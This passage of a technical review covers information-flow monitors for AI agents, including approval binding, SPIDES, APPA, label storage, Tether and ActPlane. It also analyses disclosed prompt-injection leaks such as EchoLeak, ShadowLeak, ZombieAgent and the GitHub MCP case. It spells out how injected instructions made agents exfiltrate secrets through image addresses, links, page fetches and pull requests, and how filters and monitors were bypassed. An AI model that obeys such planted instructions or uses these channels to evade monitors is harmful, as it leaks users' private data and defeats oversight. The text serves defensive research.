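S means "since", so the last part is true if an approval has occurred and no secret read has occurred since. The monitor still needs only the bit b, which a secret read sets to 1 and an approval sets back to 0.

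The rule allows the following run:

1. The assistant reads `salaries.xlsx`, and b becomes 1.
2. The assistant asks whether it may email the payroll total to the accountant. The manager says yes, and b becomes 0.
3. The assistant emails the whole salary list to the caterer.

The manager approved one message and a different one went out. The rule doesn't tie the approval to a particular message, because approval puts the monitor in the state it would be in if the assistant had never opened the file. Letting each approval cover only one send would limit the damage to one email, but that email could still be one the manager didn't approve.

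The fix is to store the recipient and content with the approval and leave b at 1. After a secret read, the monitor allows an email only if its recipient and content both match an unused approval. The email to the caterer matches no such approval, so the monitor blocks it.

The stored content has to include attachments. If the manager approves `total.pdf` by name, the assistant can overwrite the file before sending it. The monitor can catch this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and checking that the file still matches it before the email is sent. A link to an online document is harder to cover, because the document can change afterward.

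Binding the approval guarantees that the data sent is the data the manager approved, but not that the manager understood it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all what the user expects, and an approval bound to that exact file would release the raw rows. The problem is worse in run D, because the manager could read every word of the booking without noticing that it reveals the size of the bonus pool.

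### SPIDES: no untrusted influence, or a permitted recipient

A system can ask the user fewer questions by working out which releases need one. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a web browser. The user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the parts of their pages. A product description might be trusted and public, a customer review untrusted, and a saved card number readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

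As in FIDES, the context has a label, and text that would tighten it stays behind a variable until the agent inspects it. Before each action, SPIDES can check two conditions:

- *No untrusted influence*: neither the context nor the action's inputs contain untrusted data.
- *Permitted recipient*: the destination website may read everything in the context and in the inputs.

For an action that only sends data, such as typing into a form without submitting it, either condition is enough. If neither holds, SPIDES asks the user. A click or submission on a trusted site must meet the first condition, regardless of who may read the data, because the user may be logged in and the click could place an order.

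Suppose the salaries are on a payroll website that only the manager and the site itself may read, and the accountant collects figures through a web form. SPIDES then gives these results when the assistant types pay data into a form:

| Situation | Untrusted influence? | Permitted recipient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asked for the total to go into the accountant's form | No | No | Allows |
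| The same, but the assistant has inspected an untrusted review | Yes | No | Asks |
| The assistant has inspected the review and types into a form on the payroll site | Yes | Yes | Allows |
| The manager or the assistant picks the caterer's form by mistake | No | No | Allows |

The monitor can't distinguish the deliberate release to the accountant from the mistaken one to the caterer, because it treats a release as intentional when no attacker could have influenced it, and that is true of both. FIDES's rule against untrusted influence leaves the same gap for the same reason. An operator who worries more about errors could have the monitor ask for confirmation before any release to a recipient who isn't already permitted. The monitor would then ask about every deliberate release to someone new, including the one the manager has just requested.

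Checking whether the recipient is permitted can also be the wrong test, because SPIDES treats a whole website as one reader. An attacker's instruction could make the assistant type salaries into a public comment box on the payroll site. SPIDES would allow the typing and ask for approval only when the assistant tried to submit the comment. This assumes that a site does nothing important before a form is submitted, which is false of a page that publishes text as it is typed.

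Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five models on 56 attacks. In 50 of the attacks, once a hidden instruction reached the model, the test software replaced the model's choices with the attacker's. No attack succeeded. However, the simulated user could always tell a harmful request from a harmless one. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so how well it works in an office depends very much on how people answer.

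### Approvals, sanitizers and casts in APPA

Kravchenko and colleagues separate three mechanisms in APPA according to who may release data, what may leave, and how unlabeled data gets a label. Sabelfeld and Sands mention "how" as a possible addition to their four questions.

An **approval** covers one call. The monitor submits the exact call, including its recipient and text, to an authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a second language model. The approval and the call happen in one step, which uses up the approval. The context's label stays as strict as before, so a second email about pay needs its own approval. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a call that fails its label check can go out only this way, and that no permission remains afterwards.

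The operator also registers a mandate that limits what each authority may approve. This can catch some of the mistakes that SPIDES lets through. If the mandate allows the manager to release pay data only to the accountant, the caterer can't receive it even if the manager carelessly approves the release. A model under an attacker's control can't forge an approval or widen a mandate, but it can still propose a bad call that falls within the mandate, and the authority might approve it.

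A **sanitizer** is a trusted program that turns restricted data into less restricted data. The operator registers which label the sanitizer accepts and which label its output gets. For the payroll email, it could add up the pay column and label the result as readable by the manager and the accountant. The assistant could then send the total every month without asking anyone, if the label of its own context also permits the accountant.

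The program should choose its own input. If the assistant can choose the file, a misled assistant could pass in a copy containing only Ana's row, and the "total" would be her salary. Some sanitizers are also harder to trust than a sum. In Bench-Corp's onboarding-buddy task, a redactor removes personal details from the personnel file, so it has to recognise them in every form they may take.

A **cast** is a registered program that assigns a label to results from tools that nobody has labelled yet. APPA marks these results as unknown and lets the agent work with them. When the agent tries to send something that depends on them, the monitor runs a suitable cast, or blocks the attempt if none exists. For example, if an old accounting tool returns a list of bonuses, a cast could look up who has access to the original file and use that list of people as the label.

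Each cast has a ceiling, the least strict label it may assign. If the ceiling is "manager and accountant", a faulty cast can't make the bonuses public, but it could still let the accountant see bonuses meant only for the manager. The guarantee that an unlabelled tool is as safe as a correctly labelled one therefore depends on every cast being right. A cast never loosens an existing label, so it can't release the total of `salaries.xlsx`, which has a label from the start.

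When APPA refuses a call, it gives the agent a list of which of these routes are open. Removing that list lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on Bench-Corp from 88% to 35%.

### What people approve when an agent asks

SPIDES and APPA both leave some decisions to a person, who may stop reading the questions. Kravchenko and colleagues leave this problem, approval fatigue, to future work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, since asking could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave a command but not its effect. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Such reports can't show how often review works well, but *Reframing LLM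 Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also finds that most approval prompts in deployed products are a single line with the raw command.

Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers among four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
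|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact call, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The statement in the last row would say, for instance, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but the interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the statement's advantage is uncertain. The results for the exact call matter most for APPA and for the repaired event-order rule, because they suggest that people who see exactly what will happen still approve many unsafe requests. The volunteers made only a dozen decisions in about 20 minutes, so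 fatigue can hardly explain their errors. Errors could be more frequent in an office where unsafe requests are rare and people approve requests out of habit.

Asking less often does not solve the problem by itself. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because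 the second group saw a prompt only where its own rule was "ask", and Yan assigned some late recruits to it directly. The second group also did not reliably save time when the time spent setting rules is included.

SPIDES averages 1.84 approvals per task, so a user whose assistant completes twenty tasks a day would have to answer about 37 approval requests. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds to answer the most detailed prompt. At that rate, the user would spend about 20 minutes a day answering requests and, based on the study's figures, would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

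It is therefore better to let software make the decisions it can. Hossain and colleagues also ran their monitor without a person. It tracked which data each file came from, compared this with the user's instruction, and blocked anything it judged forbidden or could not assess. For one agent, unauthorised actions went through in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, while the number of harmless runs completed fell from 104 to 100. When part of the monitor's record was missing, blocking everything it could not assess reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%.

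For the payroll email, a sanitizer can release the monthly total and a narrow mandate can keep pay data from the caterer, and neither requires a prompt to the manager. The manager would then decide only on unusual releases, such as a breakdown by department that the accountant requests once. The prompt for such a release should show the recipient, the full text, the file the figures came from, and whether any department has only one employee, because that department's total is that person's salary.

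## Keeping labels on data in files, databases and memory

Run C gets past the one-bit monitor because the monitor's design assumes a clean start, which the second session doesn't have. The session's context is empty, but `notes.txt` holds the salary summary from the first session, and no rule lists that file name as secret.

An operator could repair the rule by never resetting the bit b. The monitor would then block run C's email, but after any secret read it would also block every email to an outsider for as long as the assistant exists. Label creep would no longer end with the session. If one session in ten includes a secret read, the chance that b is still 0 after twenty sessions is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Every agent that can open `notes.txt` would also have to share the bit, because a colleague's assistant with its own bit at 0 could otherwise email the file.

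### Storing the label with the data

Instead, the monitor can let the session's label reset and keep a label on each stored object. This adds two steps to context-level tracking:

1. When the assistant writes to a file, the monitor gives the file the stricter of its old label and the context's label, and stores that label with the file.
2. When any session reads the file, the monitor looks up the stored label and applies it to the context.

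In run C's first session, reading `salaries.xlsx` makes the context secret, so `notes.txt` is labeled secret when the assistant writes it. The second session starts as public but becomes secret when it reads `notes.txt`, so it cannot send the email. If it had read only `agenda.txt`, it would have stayed public and could have sent a lunch order. Keeping labels on stored data replaces the clean-start assumption with the weaker assumption that every stored object derived from a secret has the right label.

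*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' long-term memory, contains a proof for the corresponding integrity problem, in which one session saves an attacker's text and another retrieves it. The policy labels each session and memory entry tainted or untainted, and a tainted session stays tainted until it ends. A session that retrieves a tainted entry becomes tainted and so cannot send data outside. The proof covers all four of the benchmark's memory systems because it depends only on the labels. But the policy is as restrictive as the event-order rule, so an assistant that has read the inbox can't answer an email in the same session.

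The agent must not be able to change the stored labels. The system in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a memory's origin as system metadata and ignores any description of its origin or status in the text, so writing "approved for release" in a note has no effect. *MemLineage* (2026) adds signatures, because otherwise anyone who can write to the memory store unnoticed could relabel its entries. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests that a signed entry might contain the text, its label at the time of writing, and a chain of links back to the user's request.

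Labels that change with use can themselves leak a little information. Suppose the first session reads the salaries and then edits the public file `menu.txt` only if the bonus pool exceeds 200,000 euros. The edit makes the file secret; otherwise it stays public. If a later session reads the file before ordering lunch, the monitor blocks the order only if the file is secret, so the caterer can infer whether the pool exceeded 200,000 euros. Fixed labels combined with "no write down" prevent this, but the assistant would then have to save its notes in a folder reserved for pay data, and it couldn't correct the agenda after answering a question about wages.

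### Files and rows with several sources

Adding public text to a secret file leaves the whole file secret. Adding text labeled secret to a public file does more damage, because the whole file becomes secret. For example, if the assistant answers the wage question and then adds "bring sunscreen" to `agenda.txt`, the agenda becomes secret and the next lunch order fails. Labeling each line separately would limit the damage, but a plain text file has no boundaries that survive editing, so the monitor would have to work out where each line came from after every edit.

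Database rows have clearer parts. Suppose a row about the staff day contains the date, which everyone may read; a budget derived from the bonus pool, which only the manager and the accountant may read; and medical diets, which only the manager and the insurer may read. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, lets someone read a derived record only if they may read all of its sources. Under this rule, only the manager could read the row. If each cell had its own label, the assistant could fetch the date alone and still write to the caterer.

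When each cell in a database has its own label, a query's result needs the labels of all the columns the query examined, including those it did not return. For example, a search for the names of everyone who earns more than 60,000 euros returns only names, which may be public, but the list reveals that each person on it earns more than that amount.

### One label per session or one per memory

Assistants often save a summary when a session ends, such as "The manager likes the terrace, the wage bill is 2.1 million euros, and the caterer needs two days' notice." The summary is labeled secret, so an assistant that retrieves it in a later session can't email the caterer about the terrace. Splitting the summary into three memories doesn't help by itself, because each would still get the session's label.

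Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose separate labels for the memories. AgentKernel is a design for a security layer that controls an agent's access to models, tools and storage. Their example is a session that contains a user's preference (trusted, public), a private email (trusted, secret) and a web excerpt (untrusted, public). A single session label would make everything saved from it (untrusted, secret). AgentKernel instead does the following:

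1. It divides the conversation into segments whose origin it knows.
2. It extracts candidate memories.
3. For each one, it determines which segments support it.
4. It searches for the least strict labels under which the memory remains valid, accepting a small loss of usefulness up to a set limit.
5. It stores all such labels that are not comparable with each other.

A memory can have several labels because more than one source may be enough on its own to support it. If the private email and the web excerpt both give the date of the staff day, the memory could be labeled (trusted, secret) from the email or (untrusted, public) from the excerpt. Neither label is stricter on both trust and secrecy.

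Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up some safety. A session label is too strict for most memories but never too lenient, while an item label can be too lenient if the segmentation is wrong. An attacker can write a web page that imitates the start of a user's message, so that the system attributes the text after it to the user. Mistakes can also happen without an attacker. If the assistant saves "the manager is feeling generous this year" after seeing the bonus pool, the system might attribute the remark to a conversation about lunch.

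As a second defence, the operating system limits each tool to a list of files and network addresses. This stops a tool from contacting an unlisted server. But the email tool has to reach the mail server, so the list wouldn't stop it from sending a mislabelled memory to the caterer.

An operator could avoid the guesswork by having a fresh child context write each memory from a fixed set of sources and giving the memory the join of those sources' labels. This needs more model calls, and someone must choose the sources without letting secret data influence the choice.

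### Copying and renaming through a shell

Stored labels work only if the monitor detects every write. An assistant with a command line can run `mv notes.txt menu.txt`, and a monitor limited to tool calls may record only that the assistant ran a command.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that works out what such commands do. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds its network traffic at a proxy. It then translates the recording into simple actions and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them all, the monitor applies the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

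Tether keeps one label for the agent's context and others for each path, with separate labels for attributes such as a file's content, location and size. It updates them as follows:

| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file | The context takes the join of its own label and the file's |
| The agent writes text from its context | The file takes the join of its own label and the context's |
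| A command copies one file to another | The destination takes the join of the source's label and its folder's |
| A command combines several files | The destination takes the join of all the sources' labels and its folder's |
| A command deletes a file | The path goes back to the least strict label |

A rename counts as a copy followed by a deletion, so renaming `notes.txt` to `menu.txt` would give `menu.txt` the label of `notes.txt`. Tether also tracks what a new file's name may reveal, since a program that has read the salaries could create a file called `bonus-210000.txt`.

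In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second. Copying the inventory doesn't change the label on the model's context, because the contents never enter the context. An assistant could therefore back up a salary file and still be allowed to place an unrelated lunch order.

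Tether's formal model starts from labels that the operator assigns to path patterns. If each session in run C started that way, `notes.txt` would match no pattern and become public again, so the operator has to save the labels at the end of one session and load them for the next.

The model can also carry a secret in the text of a command. Suppose the assistant has read the salaries and runs

```
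sed 's/twelve/62,000/' agenda.txt > notes.txt
```

This program copies `agenda.txt` to `notes.txt` and replaces the word "twelve" with somebody's pay. It reads only `agenda.txt`, so the published update rules treat the action as a copy and give `notes.txt` the agenda's public label. The figure can't be uploaded during that session, because the upload rule also checks the context's label, but it could be uploaded in a later session that starts with a clean context. Adding the context's label to every copy would close this gap, but if an assistant had read the salaries, every copy it made of a public file would then be labelled secret.

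Tether assumes that anything a program has read may be in anything it writes afterwards. This errs on the safe side, but a recursive search that opens every file makes the agent's context secret even if it finds no match in the secret ones. When Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks but also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%), 17 of them because a command had opened secret files in this way. These figures cover only runs whose actions Tether could trace. The researchers also refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so it would probably stop more harmless work in a new setting.

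### Labels in the operating system

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels in the Linux kernel. Processes, files and network endpoints all have labels, which spread when a process reads, writes, connects or starts another process. Each object has 64 label bits, and a flow combines them with a bitwise OR. This is the one-bit monitor's update applied to up to 64 labels. ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

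The kernel can follow data through scripts that a tool-level monitor can't inspect. In 190 test runs of coding agents, ActPlane led to the correct outcome in 75.8% and FIDES in 48.9%, and the gap was widest when a script hid the forbidden action. Many of the rules were about things like running tests before saving a change, so the result is stronger evidence about how much of an agent's activity each system can observe than about how well it keeps data secret.

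For the office assistant, kernel tracking is broad but coarse. The agent's process has one set of labels, so everything it writes after reading the salaries is labeled secret. If all email goes through one mail server, a rule about connections can't distinguish email to the accountant from email to the caterer. If the assistant's model runs at an outside company, the assistant must also stay connected to that company, so the rule needs an exception.

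Labels in the kernel's memory may not last long enough for run C. *Agent-Warden* (2026) followed a renamed temporary file to an unrelated process that read it tens of seconds after the agent had finished. But the tracking lasts only while the kernel keeps a record of the file in memory, so it would not survive a restart. TaintDroid had already stored a label with each file on Android phones in 2010.

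### Stores that the system does not control

Calendars, customer databases and shared online documents are usually hosted by another company, whose service will not keep the agent's labels. In a safety test, ActPlane missed uploads and database changes that happened inside a service. Tether does not follow data through databases or background processes, though it can block both.

If the assistant has to use such a store, the operator can treat each write as sending the data to everyone who can read the store, and give everything read from it the strictest label the store might contain. The salary summary could then go into a folder that only the manager and accountant can open. The monitor could instead keep its own list of labelled documents, but the list would miss any copy a colleague made by hand.

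*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a modified version of Android for agents, keeps private values out of the store. It puts each value in a vault and gives the agent a placeholder containing the type of data, such as a home address, and a random identifier. A trusted program fills in the value when a permitted action needs it. A calendar entry that contains only the placeholder doesn't reveal the address, however often people copy it. This suits values that the model can handle without reading. If the task were to summarise salaries, the trusted program would have to write the summary. AOHP can also miss private values that nobody has marked.

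| Where the labels are | What the system can follow | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, such as FIDES with its labels saved between sessions | Separate values in tool calls | Copies and renames inside a script |
| Memory store, such as AgentKernel's | Separate memories from one session | Wrongly attributed sources, and storage reached by another route |
| Policy engine over paths, such as Tether | Files that commands copy, combine or rename | Secrets in the text of a command, and flows through databases |
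| Operating system, such as ActPlane | Processes and files on the machine | The recipient of an email, and changes inside remote services |

### Who may lower a stored label

A stored label outlives the session that set it, so somebody needs the authority to lower it. In ActPlane, whoever writes a rule may clear its labels within their own part of the process tree. An agent can clear labels from rules it wrote for itself, but not from rules it inherited from the user or operator. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which drops inherited labels, when too many have built up. This is safe only if the old process passes nothing secret to the new one, including in the command that starts it.

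The system in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* lets the platform record a release for one user, target, type of action and scope. Releasing the stored payroll total to the accountant would therefore not release it to the caterer.

*PerMIT* (2026) never changes a label in place. To make an untrusted memory trusted, the system shows it to the user and, if the user confirms it, copies exactly the displayed text into a new entry with a trusted label. The original stays untrusted. The same method would work for secrecy. The manager could approve a public copy of the payroll total while `notes.txt` stayed secret. The assistant would then have to retrieve only the copy, because reading `notes.txt` would make its context secret again.

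### Reclassifying data that already has copies

Suppose the assistant copies the public agenda into `plan.txt`. The manager then notices that the agenda names a visitor whose identity is confidential, and marks `agenda.txt` secret. `plan.txt` still has the public label it received when the assistant made the copy.

To catch this, the monitor needs a link from each copy to its source, and it has to follow those links all the way back. *MAP-Graph* checks a record's stored list of readers and any source that the record refers to directly. That would catch `plan.txt`, but a check that goes back only one step would miss a copy of `plan.txt`, because the copy's direct source still has the old label.

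A lowered label should not spread along the same links. Suppose the manager deletes the pay column from `salaries.xlsx`, leaving a list of job titles, and marks the file public. If copies took the current label of their source, `notes.txt` would become public with the pay figures still in it. Each link should therefore refer to a particular version of the source, and the manager should decide separately whether to lower the label on each older copy.

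When a file's label becomes stricter, the change also has to apply to open sessions that have already read the file. If an assistant reads the agenda at 9:55, the visitor's name is in a public context, and the assistant can still email it at 10:05 even if the manager changes the file's label at 10:00. The monitor can prevent this by keeping a list of what each open session has read and raising the session's label when the label on one of those files is raised. It can't recall an email sent at 9:58, but the manager could see from the list that the session that sent it had read the agenda.

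## Documented data leaks from agents, read against the rule

The office assistant is invented, but security researchers have made real assistants leak private data in similar ways. Seven cases they disclosed between August 2024 and June 2026 show what the rule against sending after reading a secret would have done. In most of them, the data left when a browser loaded an image, the agent opened a web page, or the user clicked a link, and the agent never called a tool for sending messages.

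Researchers staged the attack in all seven cases, and none of the cases describes a real victim. Slack (2024) found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data after the first case. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant, had affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, also reports no exploitation by criminals. The vendors have since closed the outward channel in every case except the one involving GitHub.

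The value-level verdicts below assume an agent built like FIDES. If one model read everything, the value-level verdicts would be the same as the rule's.

### Leaks through the displayed reply

Slack AI answers questions by searching a workplace's messages. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a user stores an access key in a private channel, and an attacker with an account in the same workspace posts instructions in a public one. When the user asks for the key, one search returns both messages. The reply contains a link with the key in its address, and clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server.

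A monitor that watches tool calls would have recorded a search but no send. To stop the leak, the rule has to count a reply with an outside link as a send and check it before the user sees it, because the click happens in the browser. But Slack AI searches private and public channels together, so the rule would remove outside links from most answers, including a link to a supplier's booking page that a colleague had posted. This is a fairly small loss, because the user could still read the rest of the answer.

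Value-level tracking can keep the colleague's link if software copies it straight from the message. It can refuse the attacker's link only if it treats a link as a message to the site it points to. A check on whether the user may read the reply would allow the leak, because the key belongs to the user.

Slack AI also lists the source messages for each answer. The list included only the private channel in this demonstration, but it included the attacker's channel in a second one. Such a list therefore cannot replace a provenance record that software keeps. Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient, on the grounds that any member may search public channels, but released a patch on 20 August 2024.

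*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that begins when an outsider emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Its reply includes an image whose address contains internal data, and the browser loads the image automatically, so the data leaks without a click. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Willison (2025), who had seen this type of attack in a dozen products, noted in June that it had been fixed.

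Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of domains from which the page could load images. The researchers got past all three. For the domain list, they used an allowed Microsoft Teams address that would fetch other addresses on request. A rule that exempts the company's own software suppliers would have let this request through. To stop it, the operator has to treat every image load as a send if the model wrote the image's address, whatever the domain, but Copilot could then no longer show a chart from the company's own files that way. Value-level tracking could also let the request through, because Microsoft already stores the documents and the operator may well have listed it as a permitted reader.

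A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar way to leak data through Copilot's enterprise search. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's website that contains a request, and Copilot carries it out as if the victim had typed it. Copilot searches the mailbox and replies with an image whose address contains the subject line of an email. The browser is allowed to load images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing fetches the attacker's address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it.

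In SearchLeak, Microsoft's software made images in a reply harmless only after the reply was complete, but the browser loaded each image while the text was still arriving. An event-order rule that judged the finished reply would have failed in the same way, because such rules assume that the check comes before the action. The attacker's text also arrived as the user's request, so a rule that acts only after the agent has read something untrusted would not have triggered, and an integrity label would have marked the request as trusted. The rule about secret reads does not depend on who wrote the request.

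Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the ChatGPT case, which spans two sessions. In the first, the user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page, and instructions on the page make it save a memory. Every later chat loads that memory, which contains an instruction to add an image to ChatGPT's replies. The image's address contains what the user has typed, so the macOS app sends that text to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

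In the later sessions the secret is the conversation itself, so no event looks like reading a secret file. The operator would have to count every user message as a secret read, and the app could then never load an outside image whose address the model wrote. Value-level tracking has the same problem, because if the user's messages are private and the model reads them directly, every address the model writes is private too. A rule could instead forbid saving a memory after reading a web page, which would stop the attack in the first session. But the user could then no longer ask ChatGPT to remember a restaurant's opening hours from its website. A label stored with the memory would let the user keep the note and would make the later sessions untrusted.

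OpenAI introduced a check on image addresses in December 2023, but the check ran inside each application. The web version had it, the iOS app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps had the same flaw when they came out in 2024. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024. According to Embrace The Red, a web page could still plant memories after that, because the fix only stopped data from being sent out.

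Willison (2024) reports that an app can prevent leaks through Slack's link previews by turning off previews for the messages it posts.

### Leaks through a page fetch or a pull request

By 2025 OpenAI was limiting which images ChatGPT could display, but Radware's *ShadowLeak* found no comparable limit on the pages that OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, could open. The agent can read a user's mailbox and browse the web for up to half an hour. The attacker's email in the demonstration appears to be the restructuring message that OpenAI published. When the user asks for a report on the day's emails, the agent reads the attacker's email and a genuine personnel email, then opens a page on the attacker's server with an employee's details in the web address.

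Radware says the final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, while OpenAI gives a success rate of 50%. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

The rule would have stopped the leak if it counted a page fetch as a send. But it would also have stopped many of the product's intended uses, such as comparing an emailed quote with prices online. The agent could do some browsing before opening the mailbox, but it often can't tell what to look up until it has read the mail. Value-level tracking would refuse the attacker's page, because the page's address contains text from the mailbox, and would allow a price list whose address came from the user. It would still refuse a web search for a supplier that only an email mentions, because the search would send the supplier's name to the search engine.

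After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted the agent to opening addresses exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add data to one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* presents a way around this. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* explains that the attacker supplies a set of fixed addresses, one for each character, and the agent spells out the secret by opening them in order. With 27 addresses, for 26 letters and a space, each fetch can carry up to 4.8 bits, and nine fetches can carry a nine-character name.

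This case follows the same pattern as run D, but in a real product, and the verdicts are the same. Tracking that checks only arguments would allow every fetch, because the attacker wrote each address. A control-point label or the event-order rule would block them.

Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* covered the publication in January 2026. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the agent now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index. This fix checks where an address comes from. Which indexed pages the agent opens can still depend on the mailbox's contents, but that helps only an attacker who can see the visits to those pages.

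In the GitHub case, the agent did call a tool that publishes. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), an attacker posts an issue containing instructions, and a developer asks an assistant to look through the open issues. The assistant reads the attacker's issue, then reads the developer's private repositories, then opens a pull request on the public repository with what it found. The researchers used Claude Opus 4 and a demonstration account. The leaked details included the account holder's salary and plan to move to South America.

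The rule blocks the pull request before any data leaves, provided the monitor checks which repository the call names, since the same tool can also write to private repositories that outsiders can't read. The rule would also stop a developer's assistant from correcting a spelling mistake in a public project after it had read private notes. Value-level tracking would allow that correction while still blocking the leak.

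Invariant Labs proposes a different event-order rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This rule stops the attack earlier, at the private read, so the private data never reaches the model. It also stops an agent from copying a bug fix between two public repositories, even though doing so could not reveal anything private. An operator would need a separate provision for searches across all of a user's repositories, because they don't target a single repository.

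Claude Desktop, the application used in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call. Invariant Labs also argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by changing its server, because the server carried out the agent's requests. Each operator therefore has to supply the rule.

### The verdicts together

| Case | Events, in order | Source and send that the rule must list | Does the rule stop the leak? | Ordinary task it also stops | Value-level tracking |
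|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (2024) | Search returns attacker's and private messages; reply shows link; user clicks | Private messages; reply with an outside link | Yes, if it checks the reply before display | Passing on a supplier's link that a colleague posted | Stops it if a link counts as a message to its site |
| ChatGPT memory (2024) | Read web page, save memory; new session; load memory, user types, reply loads image | User's own messages; loading an image | Yes | Showing any outside image whose address the model wrote | Same as the rule |
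| EchoLeak (2025) | Search returns outside email and internal documents; reply loads image | Internal documents; loading an image from any domain | Yes, if Microsoft's domains have no exemption | Showing a chart from company files | Stops it unless Microsoft is a permitted reader |
| GitHub (2025) | Read public issue, read private repositories, open public pull request | Private repositories; pull request on a public one | Yes | Correcting public text after reading private notes | Stops it and allows the correction |
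| ShadowLeak (2025) | Read mailbox, fetch page with data in its address | Mailbox; page fetch | Yes, if the monitor runs at OpenAI | Comparing an emailed quote with prices online | Stops it and allows addresses free of mailbox data |
| ZombieAgent (2026) | Read mailbox, open fixed links in a chosen order | Mailbox; page fetch | Yes, on the same condition | The same | Stops it only with a control-point label |
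| SearchLeak (2026) | User clicks link containing a request; search mailbox; reply loads image | Mailbox; loading an image from any domain | Only if it acts before the browser receives the text | Showing a picture from company files | As for EchoLeak, and also only if it acts in time |

A rule that listed only tools called "send" would have stopped none of these leaks. With the right list, it could have stopped all of them, but it would have restricted some agents much more than others. Removing outside images from a reply barely limits what an agent can do. Forbidding a research agent to browse after it has read the mailbox prevents it from doing much of its job, and value-level tracking helps most in such cases.

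### What a log of network traffic adds

These assistants' answers often gave no sign of a leak. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and set up one server to serve malicious web pages and another to record every request that sent it data. The user always asked for a summary of a page. The agent's software fetched a preview and placed the page's text and description in the model's context, which also contained secrets such as an access key.

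The researchers varied the position of the instructions on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions called for the secret in one piece or four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The recording server received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those runs, the final reply to the user looked harmless, so a check on replies would have caught about one leak in twenty. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the server received no requests.

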